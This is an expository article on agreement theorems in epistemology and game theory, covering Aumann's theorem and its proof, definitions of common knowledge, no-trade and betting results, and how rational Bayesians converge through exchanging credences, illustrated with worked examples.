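# Agreement theorems, common priors and the case for epistemic modesty

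## Priors, private information and common knowledge

Agreement theorems describe when rational people can knowingly hold different opinions. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the first in 1976. It shows that two rational people with the same prior probabilities must hold the same opinion on a question if their current opinions on it are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. People still disagree, often after long discussion, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about what this implies. Some recommend epistemic modesty, which means letting the views of equally or better placed people largely determine one's own. Others put more trust in the inside view, the opinion a person reaches from her own reading of the evidence and arguments.

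Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a certain disease. Ames has seen a blood test and puts the chance at 50%. Boyd has seen a scan and puts it at about 3%. Both are competent and honest, and neither has seen the other's result. If Ames learns only Boyd's estimate, does she have a reason to change her own?

### Credences and how evidence changes them

The doctors' numbers are credences, the probabilities they assign to a claim. Suppose both know that 100 of every 1,000 patients like this one have the disease. Each then starts with a credence of 10%. This is their prior, the credence they hold before considering the evidence at issue. The blood test is positive for 90% of patients who have the disease and for 10% of those who don't. Of the 1,000 patients, 90 sick people and 90 healthy people therefore test positive. Ames's patient is one of those 180, so Ames's credence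 that the patient has the disease should be 90/180, or 50%.

Ames has conditioned on her evidence, which means she has dropped every possibility it rules out and kept the rest in their old proportions. Her posterior credence in a hypothesis H after learning E is P(H and E) divided by P(E), where P is her prior.

Boyd does the same with the scan, which shows a shadow in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. His patient's scan is clear. 20 of the sick and 720 of the healthy have clear scans, so the probability that his patient is sick is 20/740, or 2.7%.

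So the two doctors have a common prior, and their credences differ only because their information differs. If the tests err independently of each other, someone who saw both results would count 18 sick patients and 72 healthy ones, giving a credence of 20%. This differs from both doctors' figures and from their average (about 26%). Ames can reach 20% without looking at the scan. Boyd's credence would have been 31% if the scan had shown a shadow, so she can infer from his 3% that it was clear, provided she knows what kind of evidence he had and how he reasons from it. Here she clearly has a reason to revise her credence. Disagreements outside textbooks are harder because she may not know what kind of evidence Boyd had or how he reasons from it, and may doubt that he started from the same prior.

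### States of the world and information partitions

Theorists reason about what people know of each other's knowledge by listing the possible states of the world. Each state specifies every relevant fact, including what each person has observed. The doctors' problem has eight states, one for each combination of disease or no disease, a positive or negative test, and a clear or shadowed scan.

An information partition divides the possible states into cells that don't overlap, and an agent learns only which cell contains the true state. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives an example in which a stranger is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, each with probability 25%. One observer learns the stranger's sex, so the cells of that observer's partition are women and men. Another learns the stranger's age, so the cells are old and young. If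 the stranger is an old woman, the first observer is certain that the stranger is a woman, while the second assigns this a probability of 50%.

Knowledge has an exact meaning in this setting: a person knows a claim when it is true in every state of her cell.

### Two definitions of common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term in 1969. Aumann gave a second definition, in terms of partitions, which replaces the endless chain with a structure that can be drawn.

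Suppose a referee rolls a die and gives Ann and Bob different partial reports of the result.

| | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ann's partition | {1, 2} {3, 4} {5, 6} |
| Bob's partition | {1, 3} {2, 4} {5} {6} |
| Finest common coarsening | {1, 2, 3, 4} {5, 6} |

Coarsening a partition means merging some of its cells. The finest common coarsening is the most detailed partition that can be reached both by merging Ann's cells and by merging Bob's. The blog post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* describes how to construct it by pooling both people's cells and merging those that overlap until none do. Aumann defines a claim as common knowledge when it is true throughout the cell of this coarsening that contains the true state.

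Say the die shows 1. Ann's cell is {1, 2} and Bob's is {1, 3}, so both know that the roll is at most 3. But Ann can't rule out a 2, and if the roll were 2, Bob's cell would be {2, 4} and he couldn't rule out a 4. So Ann doesn't know that Bob knows the roll is at most 3, which means this isn't common knowledge. They do have common knowledge that the roll is at most 4, because that holds everywhere in {1, 2, 3, 4}, and reasoning about what Ann thinks Bob thinks, however many levels deep, never leads outside that set.

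This also shows why the two definitions agree. Each cell of the coarsening is made up of whole cells from each person's partition. If a claim is true throughout a coarse cell, both people therefore know it at every state there. "Both know it" is then also true throughout the cell, and the same argument applies to every further link in the chain of knowledge. Conversely, if the claim is false at some state in the coarse cell that contains the true state, a path leads from the true state to that one, alternating between the two people's cells. The chain then fails at the link that matches the length of the path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls states joined in this way "reachable" from each other.

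All this assumes that Ann knows which reports Bob might have received, that Bob knows she knows, and so on. The model therefore includes a good deal of common knowledge before anyone receives a report.

### What a public announcement adds

The muddy-children puzzle shows that it matters whether a fact is common knowledge or merely known to everyone. Dora, Eli and Finn all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. A teacher asks the children to stand if they know their own foreheads are muddy. Nobody stands, however often the teacher asks. Then the teacher announces that at least one child is muddy, which all three could already see, and starts asking again. Nobody stands at the first or second request, but all three stand at the third.

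The eight states here form the corners of a cube, with one direction for each child's face. Each child is unsure only about his or her own face, so each of the child's cells is a pair of corners joined by an edge. Any corner can be reached from any other along the edges, so before the announcement the common coarsening is the whole cube and nothing of interest is common knowledge. Everyone knows that someone is muddy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but not everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it. Dora can suppose that her own face is clean. Eli could then suppose that his is clean too, in which case Finn would see two clean faces and couldn't rule out that nobody is muddy.

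The announcement publicly removes the corner where all three children are clean. When no one stands at the first request, that removes the three corners with exactly one muddy child, because a lone muddy child would have seen two clean faces and stood up. The second silence removes the corners with two muddy children, leaving only the corner where all three are muddy. Aaronson tells the story with a hundred muddy children, who stand at the hundredth request. In that version, "everyone knows that everyone knows" that someone is muddy already held to ninety-nine levels before the teacher spoke, but the children still needed the announcement to work out that they were muddy themselves.

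It matters that the teacher spoke aloud, because whispering the same thing to each child would have changed nothing. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, takes a similar example from the philosopher Daniel Greco. Students each win $10 if, without conferring, they all write down the same US state, which can't be the one they are in. "Maine" is the obvious answer if their professor mentions to the whole class that she grew up there, but not if she whispers it to each student as a secret. Even if she also whispers to each student that she has told everyone, but that each of the others believes he is the only one who knows, the fact still doesn't seem public. Many philosophers conclude that no finite number of layers of knowledge about what others know makes a fact public. Lederman is less sure, because people lose track of such sentences after a few layers. The cases with more layers may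 seem different from a public announcement only because the students in them would be confused.

### How often people have it

The worry that an infinite chain is too much for a human mind to hold is weaker than it looks. Lederman points out that a person can effortlessly believe, of every number n above zero, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly n times. Lewis's own answer was that the links are implications of a public event, and nobody has to think through them one by one.

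Communication does not always produce common knowledge. In the coordinated-attack problem, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by a messenger who has to cross the enemy camp and might be captured. The general who sends a message wants confirmation that it arrived, and the one who confirms wants to know that the confirmation arrived. Every confirmation needs another, so no number of safe crossings gives them common knowledge of the plan.

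Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) made this exact. Lederman presents a slightly simpler version by the economist Stephen Morris. Two players, Row and Column, each choose action A or action B, and a fair coin decides whether B is worth taking. If it is, they get 1 each if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses 2. If it isn't, a player who chooses B loses 2 whatever the other does. Action A always yields 0. Only Row sees the coin. When B is worth taking, Row's computer emails Column's, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability of being lost. Each player then sees only how many messages his own computer sent.

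Suppose Column's computer has sent nothing. Either the coin fell the wrong way or Row's first message was lost. The coin is much the more likely explanation, so Column plays A. Now suppose Row's computer has sent one message. Either that message was lost or Column's reply was. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. Column has therefore probably sent nothing and will play A. A possible gain of 1 doesn't justify risking a more likely loss of 2, so Row also plays A. The same reasoning applies to Column after one message, then to Row after two, and so on without end, so the players still choose A after a thousand messages.

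Almost nobody believes that real people would behave like this. In his thesis *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman imagines the generals explaining to their king that seventeen delivered messages were not enough. He concludes that people coordinate well without common knowledge, and that simpler psychology explains how. The result is also fragile. Rubinstein noted that rational players can coordinate on B if the number of messages is capped in advance.

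Timing is a problem even when every message arrives. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) consider a message that takes either one or two seconds, sent at a moment the receiver doesn't know. After two seconds the sender is sure that it has arrived. But the receiver may have only just got it, and may think it was sent one second ago, in which case the sender would not yet be sure. Each further step in the chain of who knows what takes more time, so the chain is never complete. Strictly speaking, nothing said in a video call can become common knowledge, because of the delays, and neither can a handshake, because human perception has tiny delays too. Gonczarowski and Moses see this as a fault in the definition. Their own definition links what the sender knows when she sends the message to what the receiver knows when he receives it, even if those moments differ. Messages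 sent by carrier pigeon can create common knowledge in this sense, and it still supports an agreement theorem.

Lederman has another argument that would rule out common knowledge even for people looking at the same object. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Alice and Bob see a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Eyesight is inexact, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it would look 298 cm tall to Alice. Repeating this step enough times reaches 100 cm, so it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replies that people can often rule out some of the intermediate heights beforehand, and that a single gap in the range keeps the argument from reaching 100 cm.

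For the question of disagreement, it matters most whether something slightly weaker than common knowledge is enough. Gonczarowski and Moses note that agreement does not follow from any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Weakening every level a little works much better. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with "common p-belief", in which everyone gives a claim probability at least p, gives probability at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. They showed that people in this position must approximately agree. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) extends the idea to any probability space. It allows each person to be slightly unable to tell whether the shared situation obtains, and allows the claim to fail occasionally when it does. The gap between two people's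 posteriors is then bounded by an amount that depends on the size of these two departures. Perfect common knowledge may well be rare or non-existent, but that alone doesn't make the theorem irrelevant to people who have come close to it.

### Scoring a credence

Two people can agree and both be badly wrong, so we also need a way to compare credences with the facts. A single outcome doesn't refute a credence of 50%, but a long record of outcomes can count against the person who holds such credences.

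A forecaster is well calibrated if the claims to which she gives probability p turn out true in a share p of cases. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days for which she says 30%. Squared error measures how far a credence was from the truth. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and squares the difference between that number and the credence. A credence of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 either way, while Boyd's 2.7% has an error of almost 0 if the patient is healthy and about 0.95 if the patient is sick. Someone whose credence is p can expect the lowest squared error by reporting p rather than exaggerating.

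A person can be perfectly calibrated and know very little. A doctor who gave each of the 1,000 patients a 10% chance of disease would be exactly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.09. A doctor who conditioned on the blood test would also be calibrated, but the error would fall to about 0.055, and to about 0.038 with the scan as well.

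## Aumann's theorem and its proof

Two people with a common prior can hold different credences because they have different evidence, as Ames and Boyd did, but not if those credences are common knowledge. Aumann proved this in a four-page note, *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He wrote that he published it "with some diffidence" because it is "mathematically trivial" once the right definitions are in place.

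### The proof, line by line

Ann and Bob start from the same prior p, and each then learns which cell of an information partition contains the true state. A claim A corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. The theorem is this:

> If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for A is q₁ and that Bob's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

We can use the referee's die as an example. Ann and Bob have the same partitions as before, the die again shows 1, and A is the claim that the roll is 1 or 4.

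1. Let P be the common cell, meaning the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Here it is {1, 2, 3, 4}. It consists of whole cells of Ann's that don't overlap, {1, 2} and {3, 4}.
2. Whatever is common knowledge is true throughout P. So Ann's posterior is q₁ in every one of her cells inside P. In the example, half of {1, 2} lies in A and so does half of {3, 4}, so q₁ is 1/2.
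3. For each of these cells C, conditioning gives q₁ = p(A and C)/p(C), and therefore p(A and C) = q₁ × p(C).
4. Add up these equations for all of Ann's cells inside P. The left sides add up to p(A and P) and the right sides to q₁ × p(P). So q₁ = p(A and P)/p(P), which is the probability of A within the common cell according to the prior.
5. The same steps work for Bob's cells, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and give q₂ = p(A and P)/p(P). This is the same number, so q₁ = q₂.

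The proof relies on the fact that if every part of a whole contains the same proportion of something, so does the whole. Step 2 depends on common knowledge and step 5 on the common prior. If Ann and Bob had different priors, each person's posterior would equal the probability of A given P under their own prior, and the two posteriors could differ.

Aumann also assumed that Ann and Bob know each other's partitions. He argued that this does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof relies on further assumptions missing from the usual one-sentence summary, such as common knowledge that both people condition on the same prior.

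### Why knowing each other's credences is not enough

Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states, which we can treat as the faces of a four-sided die. The claim is again that the roll is 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the roll is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is a 4.

| Roll | Ann's cell | Ann's credence | Bob's cell | Bob's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
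| 1 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 2 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 3 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

Say the die shows 1. Ann knows that the roll is 1 or 2, and Bob's credence would be 1/3 in either case, so she knows his credence. Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 whatever the roll. Each therefore knows both numbers, and the numbers differ. But for all Bob knows, the roll is 3. In that case Ann couldn't rule out a 4, so she wouldn't know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his credence, which means it isn't common knowledge. The common cell contains all four rolls, and Bob's credence isn't the same for all of them. (If they announced their credences in turn, his would soon rise to 1/2.)

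Over the four rolls, Bob's credence averages 1/2, the same as Ann's. With a common prior, two people's average credences over the common cell always match, because each equals the probability of the claim within that cell. If a credence is common knowledge, it is constant throughout the cell and so equals its own average.

Ann and Bob can even have common knowledge that their credences differ. Suppose Bob has looked at a tossed coin in front of Ann, who hasn't seen it. Her credence in heads is 1/2 and his is either 0 or 1, and both facts are common knowledge. The theorem still holds because Bob's actual credence isn't common knowledge. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring 1997), a survey of the work that followed Aumann's note, gives an equivalent example. But Ann and Bob can't have common knowledge that his credence is higher, because then his average would be higher too. Similarly,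 Pawlowitsch and colleagues show that if it is common knowledge that each person's credence lies in a certain range, the two ranges must overlap. So it can't be common knowledge that Ann's credence is above 60% and Bob's is below 40%.

### Weaker assumptions

Few real people meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so much of the later work asks how far each condition can be relaxed.

Monderer and Samet proved in 1989 that if two posteriors are common p-belief, rather than common knowledge, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) halved this limit to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn that holds one red ball, nine white ones and one blue one. Ann learns whether the ball is blue, and Bob learns whether it is red. The ball is white. Ann is certain that it isn't blue, but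 Bob can't tell white from blue, so he is only 90% sure that it isn't blue. Whenever the ball is white, each of them is 90% sure that it is white, and so 90% sure of the other's credence. Their credences that the ball isn't blue are therefore common 0.9-belief, and differ by exactly 0.1, which is the limit. Pawlowitsch and colleagues give a similar limit of 2(δ + ε), where δ and ε are the sizes of their two departures from common knowledge. If both are 1%, the posteriors can differ by at most four percentage points.

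Aumann's theorem also holds approximately when the priors differ slightly. Many different priors can lead to the same present credences, because a person's credences fix the relative probabilities of the states within each cell but not the cell's prior probability. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman considers every prior that could have produced Ann's credences and every prior that could have produced Bob's, and finds the closest pair. For two people, his distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two priors give to any one event. If Ann's and Bob's posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, they differ by at most δ. When the common cell contains every state, this follows from the averaging in Aumann's proof, since each person's posterior then equals the claim's probability under that person's prior.

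This also means that Ann and Bob can satisfy the theorem without starting from the same prior. In one of Hellman's examples there are eight states. Ann initially gives 1/9 to each of states 1 to 6 and 1/6 to each of states 7 and 8. Bob gives 1/16 to each of states 1 to 4 and 3/16 to each of the others. Ann then learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and Bob learns whether it is in the first four or the last four. Each now treats the states that remain possible as equally likely, just as they would if both had started by giving 1/8 to every state, so the theorem applies to them. Further information can reduce the distance between two people's priors but never increase it.

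People with information partitions always know what they don't know, which philosophers call negative introspection. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that agreement still follows without it if people know only true things and know that they know them. Consider a watchman who hears the alarm if there is a fire but never notices silence. During a fire he knows that there is one. At other times he thinks there may or may not be a fire. If he noticed that he didn't know of a fire, he could infer that there wasn't one. The sets of states he considers possible are {fire} and {fire, no fire}, which overlap and so don't form a partition. Because such sets can overlap, the proof removes the smaller sets from the larger ones before adding them up. If a third of a set lies in A, and a third of a smaller set inside it does too, then so does a third of what remains.

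Samet also explained why limited minds might lack negative introspection. "I don't know that X" is at least as complicated as X, and there is no limit to how complicated X can be. Someone who can only handle claims up to a certain complexity therefore can't be aware of everything she doesn't know.

Making a summary of the group's credences public can be enough to guarantee agreement. In *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics*, McKelvey and Page (1983) proved that if people have the same prior and a suitable summary of their credences is common knowledge, all the credences must be equal. The average is a suitable summary, as is any sum of terms that each rise with one person's credence. The result is easy to explain for the average. Someone whose credence varies with her evidence has, on average, a higher credence when the claim is true than when it is false. If anyone's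 credence varied within the common cell, the group's average would therefore tend to be higher when the claim was true. But the average is common knowledge, so it is constant throughout the cell. This means nobody's credence can vary there, so Aumann's theorem applies to all of them. McKelvey and Page had in mind market prices and the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's estimates and revise their own.

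A similar result holds for decisions. In a story that Bonanno and Nehring retell, two detectives who learned the same rules at the same police school work separately on a murder. The night before they must decide whom to arrest, they tell each other their plans but none of their clues. Once the plans are common knowledge, the detectives must be planning to arrest the same person. This requires the school's rules to satisfy the sure-thing principle, under which a detective who would arrest the butler whatever a blood test showed should arrest him without waiting for the test.

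Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that the formal proof needs a much stronger principle than the blood-test version. Suppose the school teaches detectives to arrest nobody if they can't rule out any of the three suspects. If they can rule out exactly one, they should arrest whichever of the other two comes first alphabetically. Columbo has ruled out C and plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues and plans no arrest. Columbo would also arrest A if he had ruled out B, so Maigret still can't rule out anyone when he hears the plan. They go on disagreeing openly, although neither has broken the blood-test version of the principle. Credences avoid this problem because conditional probabilities always average in the way the proof requires.

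### Bets and trade

Two people who disagree seem to have an opportunity to bet. Suppose that, in the game with the four-sided die, Ann offers to buy a ticket from Bob for 40 cents that pays $1 if the roll is 1 or 4. The roll is 1, so she values the ticket at 50 cents and he values it at 33 cents, and both seem to gain from the sale.

But Bob would refuse to sell if the roll were 4. So if Ann has learned that the roll is high, she should realise that he would sell only if it were 3, which would make the ticket worthless. She would therefore want to buy only after a low roll. Bob can work this out too, so if Ann wants to buy, he knows that the roll is 1 or 2. That makes the ticket worth 50 cents, and he refuses to sell it for 40.

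Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a general no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They assume that traders are risk-averse and that their holdings are Pareto optimal given their prior beliefs, so no exchange could make one trader better off without making another worse off. The traders then receive private information, which may change how much they value what they hold. They still can't agree on any trade. If they did, it would be common knowledge that each of them was willing to make it. Averaging over the common cell, as in Aumann's proof, shows that they would also have been willing to arrange the same trade for that set of states before receiving the information. For risk-averse traders, this would mean that the original holdings could have been improved, which contradicts the assumption that they were optimal.

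People do trade. Some need cash or insurance, so their initial holdings weren't optimal. Others may have different priors, and Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, studied when trade remains impossible despite those differences.

Bets also provide an exact test for a common prior. A bet here gives each person a gain or loss in every state, and in each state these add up to zero. If people have a common prior, no bet can give all of them a positive expected gain in every state, because their average gains under that prior must also add up to zero. Yossi Feinberg and several others proved the converse, that if there is no such bet, some common prior could have produced everyone's credences.

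Samet's *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (1998) gave a short geometric proof. The priors that could have produced Ann's credences form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. The same is true of Bob's. If the two sets have no prior in common, a flat surface separates them. The equation for this surface gives the stakes of a bet that has a positive expected value under all of Ann's priors and a negative one under all of Bob's, so Bob is willing to take the other side.

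This test can reveal a conflict even when two people don't knowingly disagree about any claim. Suppose Ann learns whether a four-sided die landed in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, while Bob learns whether it landed in {2, 3} or {1, 4}. Each treats the two remaining rolls as equally likely, except that Ann considers 1 twice as likely as 2 when she learns that the roll is one of those two. A common prior would have to make 1 twice as likely as 2, 2 as likely as 3, 3 as likely as 4, and 4 as likely as 1, which is impossible. Yet Ann's credence in a claim that is true for some rolls and false for others is never common knowledge, because it always depends on which pair she learns. Both nevertheless find the following bet attractive whatever the roll.

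| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's gain | $4 | −$7 | $6 | −$5 |
| Bob's gain | −$4 | $7 | −$6 | $5 |

Ann expects to gain 33 cents if she learns that the roll is 1 or 2, and 50 cents if she learns that it is 3 or 4. Bob expects to gain 50 cents in either of his cells.

If priors are almost common, such bets exist but aren't very attractive. Hellman calculates that if the distance between two people's priors is below one in a billion, they might have to stake billions of dollars for both to expect to gain more than a few pennies.

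### What does not follow

The theorem applies only to people whose credences are already common knowledge, so it doesn't imply that Ames and Boyd were irrational to hold different credences before they compared notes. If two people disagree when their credences are common knowledge, at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false, but the theorem doesn't show which. Aumann recognised that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily". He thought this might be evidence against common priors, or might arise because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

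Agreement also doesn't mean that people have fully used their combined evidence. In the game with the six-sided die, Ann knows that the roll is 1 or 2 and Bob knows that it is 1 or 3. Together they have enough information to be certain that it is 1. Yet it is common knowledge that both assign credence 1/2 to the claim that the roll is 1 or 4.

The theorem also doesn't imply that people who disagree should compromise. Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where Ann and Bob initially consider every bias equally likely. Someone who has seen h heads in n tosses should then have a credence of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss will be heads. Suppose each tosses the coin once in private, and Ann gets heads and Bob gets tails. Their credences are 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other their credences, each can infer the other's result, and both move to 1/2. That is midway between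 their original credences, but if both had tossed heads, both would have started at 2/3 and moved to 3/4.

The right answer also depends on how much evidence supports each credence. Ann's would also be 2/3 if she had made four tosses and got three heads. If Bob knew this, and Ann knew he had made a single toss, both should move to 4/7. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, each may reasonably give more weight to their own credence, and hearing the other's once may not bring them to the same number.

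## How exchanging opinions brings Bayesians to agreement

Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how people's credences become common knowledge. Announcing them once may not be enough, because Bob may revise his credence when he hears Ann's, and she may revise hers when she hears his. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), by the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis, shows that if two people have a common prior and finite information partitions, and they keep taking turns announcing their current credences, they eventually reach the same one.

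### Taking turns

In the game with the four-sided die, Ann learns whether the roll is low or high, and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. The claim is that the roll is 1 or 4. The die shows 1, and Ann speaks first.

| Speaker | Credence | Rolls ruled out | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | none | She would say 1/2 after any roll |
| Bob | 1/3 | 4 | After a 4 he would say 1 |
| Ann | 1/2 | 3 | She now knows it isn't a 4, so after a 3 she would say 0 |
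| Bob | 1/2 | none | Only 1 and 2 remain, and he can't tell them apart |

Ann says 1/2 both times, but Bob learns something only from her second answer, because by then some roll would have led her to say something else. The muddy children's silence is informative for the same reason.

Each time someone speaks, both people can discard every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. Because there are finitely many states, they must eventually reach a point where neither person's announcement would rule out any more. Each person's credence is then the same in every state that is still publicly possible. Both credences are therefore common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

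Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people exchanging opinions can repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. Someone who keeps repeating her opinion therefore isn't necessarily ignoring the other person.

### Agreeing too early

People can also agree before they have used all their evidence, as in the game with the six-sided die. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives another example, in which two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their numbers match. Both put the probability at 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although they could settle the question by naming their rolls.

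Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. For almost every prior, people reach in one step the credence they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. The review shows why with slightly loaded dice, whose six faces have different probabilities between 16.4% and 17.0%. The first person's credence is now the probability of the number she rolled, so stating it reveals her roll. This works only if people state their credences very precisely, because most of the rolls would give the same credence when rounded to the nearest whole percentage.

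The order in which people speak can matter too. Polemarchakis (2016) gives an example in *Rational Dialogs* with six equally likely squares. Ann learns the row and Bob learns the column. The table shows the probability of the claim in each square. The last probability can be anything between 0 and 1 and is set here at 1/2.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

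The true square is at the top left. If Ann speaks first, she says 1/3. She would have said 1/2 for the bottom row, so Bob can identify the square and becomes certain the claim is true. If Bob speaks first, he says 1/2, which rules out only the right-hand column. Ann's credence is now 1/2 whichever row she is in, so Bob learns nothing from her reply, and they stay at 1/2. In another of Polemarchakis's examples, an official announces something both people already know, and this causes them to stay at 1/2 when they would otherwise have found the truth.

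People who already agree can still learn from each other, as with the coin of unknown bias. In the review's last example, a coin is biased 90% towards either heads or tails, with equal probability, and someone tosses it twice. Two people each see one toss, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When one says so, the other moves to about 94%, because they may have seen different tosses. The first then moves to 94% as well.

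### What a rational conversation can look like

Polemarchakis also proved that any finite series of credences strictly between 0 and 1 could be a conversation between two rational people with a common prior, provided that the last two numbers match. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that even a conversation that breaks off in disagreement could have continued to a rational agreement. The only restriction is that if one person announces a credence of 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately, because being certain amounts to claiming a proof.

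Suppose Bob and Ann take turns stating how probable they think a claim is. Bob says 50%, Ann says 25%, Bob says 75% and Ann says 75%. Bob seems to become more confident because Ann is doubtful. *Rational Dialogues* gives a method for finding a situation in which this makes sense. In one such situation, the claim is that a lottery ticket wins. Someone draws the ticket from 22 arranged in rows and columns, then tells Ann its row and Bob its column.

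| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 winning, 1 losing | 8 losing |
| Row 2 | none | 8 winning |
| Row 3 | 2 losing | none |

The ticket comes from row 1, column 1. Half the tickets in each column win, so Bob says 50%, which doesn't tell Ann the column. Ann says 25%, because 3 of the 12 tickets in her row win. If the ticket were in row 2 or 3, she would have been certain whether it won, so Bob now knows it is in row 1. Three of the four tickets in row 1 of his column win, so he says 75%. He would have said 0% if the ticket were in column 2, so Ann now knows it is in column 1 and also says 75%.

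Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis build such cases backwards from the final agreement. To add a number at the start of the conversation, they add winning and losing tickets so that the new first speaker would announce that number whatever he had been told. If one of the added tickets had been drawn, the other person would know whether it had won. When she announces that she is uncertain, both know that none of those tickets was drawn, and the rest of the conversation proceeds as before. In one of their examples, both people say 25% twice and then both say 75%.

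An outsider with only a transcript therefore can't prove that the speakers are irrational or have different priors, unless one of them contradicts a certainty. This doesn't make strange conversations likely to be rational, since the proof allows any prior and any evidence that would produce the numbers in the transcript. Someone who knew the speakers' evidence could often rule these out.

Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, found a stricter test for conversations that never end, where both people announce their credences at the same time in each round. If the credences stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, a common prior requires the gaps between them to add up to a finite total over the whole conversation. Gaps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on meet this requirement, but gaps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on don't, because their sum grows without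 limit. For example, if Ann's credence drifts down from 50% and Bob's drifts up from 17%, with gaps that follow the second pattern, they can't have a common prior even though both credences approach 31%.

Two people with a common prior are like one person with different information. If we listen to Ann in some rounds and Bob in the others, we should hear credences that a single learner could have had. A learner's changes of mind add up to a finite total if her situation had a positive prior probability. But if we switch between Ann and Bob every round, the gaps between their credences become changes of mind, and these add up to infinity.

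Nobody could apply this test to a real conversation, because any finite part of a dialogue is consistent with a common prior, as Di Tillio and colleagues note. They also show that the restriction does not apply to conversations with a prior probability of zero.

### Why rational disagreement is unpredictable

In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) proved that if people have a common prior, nobody can tell another person in which direction that person's future opinion will differ from the speaker's current one. This should hold at every point in a conversation.

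The word "tell" matters because Ann can correctly predict a disagreement if she keeps the prediction to herself. When the four-sided die shows 1, she knows before the conversation starts that Bob's credence will be 1/3 when he first speaks, which is below her 1/2. But suppose she tells him, "I expect your next credence to be lower than mine." After a high roll she would have expected it to be higher, because it would be either 1/3 or 1, with an average of 2/3. Bob can therefore infer that the roll is low, so his credence becomes 1/2 and her prediction is false.

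Hanson's proof uses the same averaging as Aumann's. Within the common cell, Ann's credence and her expectation of Bob's credence have the same average. If it is common knowledge that one of these two quantities is never lower than the other, they must be equal throughout the cell. The result still holds if Bob gets new private evidence in the meantime, whereas Ann and Bob might then never reach agreement through a series of announcements. Hanson hoped this robustness would make his result easier to test.

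Ordinary arguments seem to fail the test badly. Aaronson imagines that a friend gives you a liberal opinion and you reply with a more conservative one. You would expect the friend's next opinion to be more liberal than yours, and you could safely say so.

In an example from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Aaronson says she should expect Bob's new credence to be 90% on average, not the 10% or 15% she might hope for. His claim is slightly too strong, because the die game shows that a speaker may privately know that the reply will be lower. But 90% is the right average for a listener who shares their prior, hears the whole conversation and has no private evidence, and Aaronson's later proofs need only this weaker version.

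### How many messages it takes

Aaronson found that honest and rational people who take turns announcing their credences need at most 1/(δε²) messages to reach approximate agreement. This means that, under their common prior, their credences are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. He had at first suspected that such people fail to agree because the process could be extremely long, but his result shows that this isn't the reason if they are satisfied with approximate agreement.

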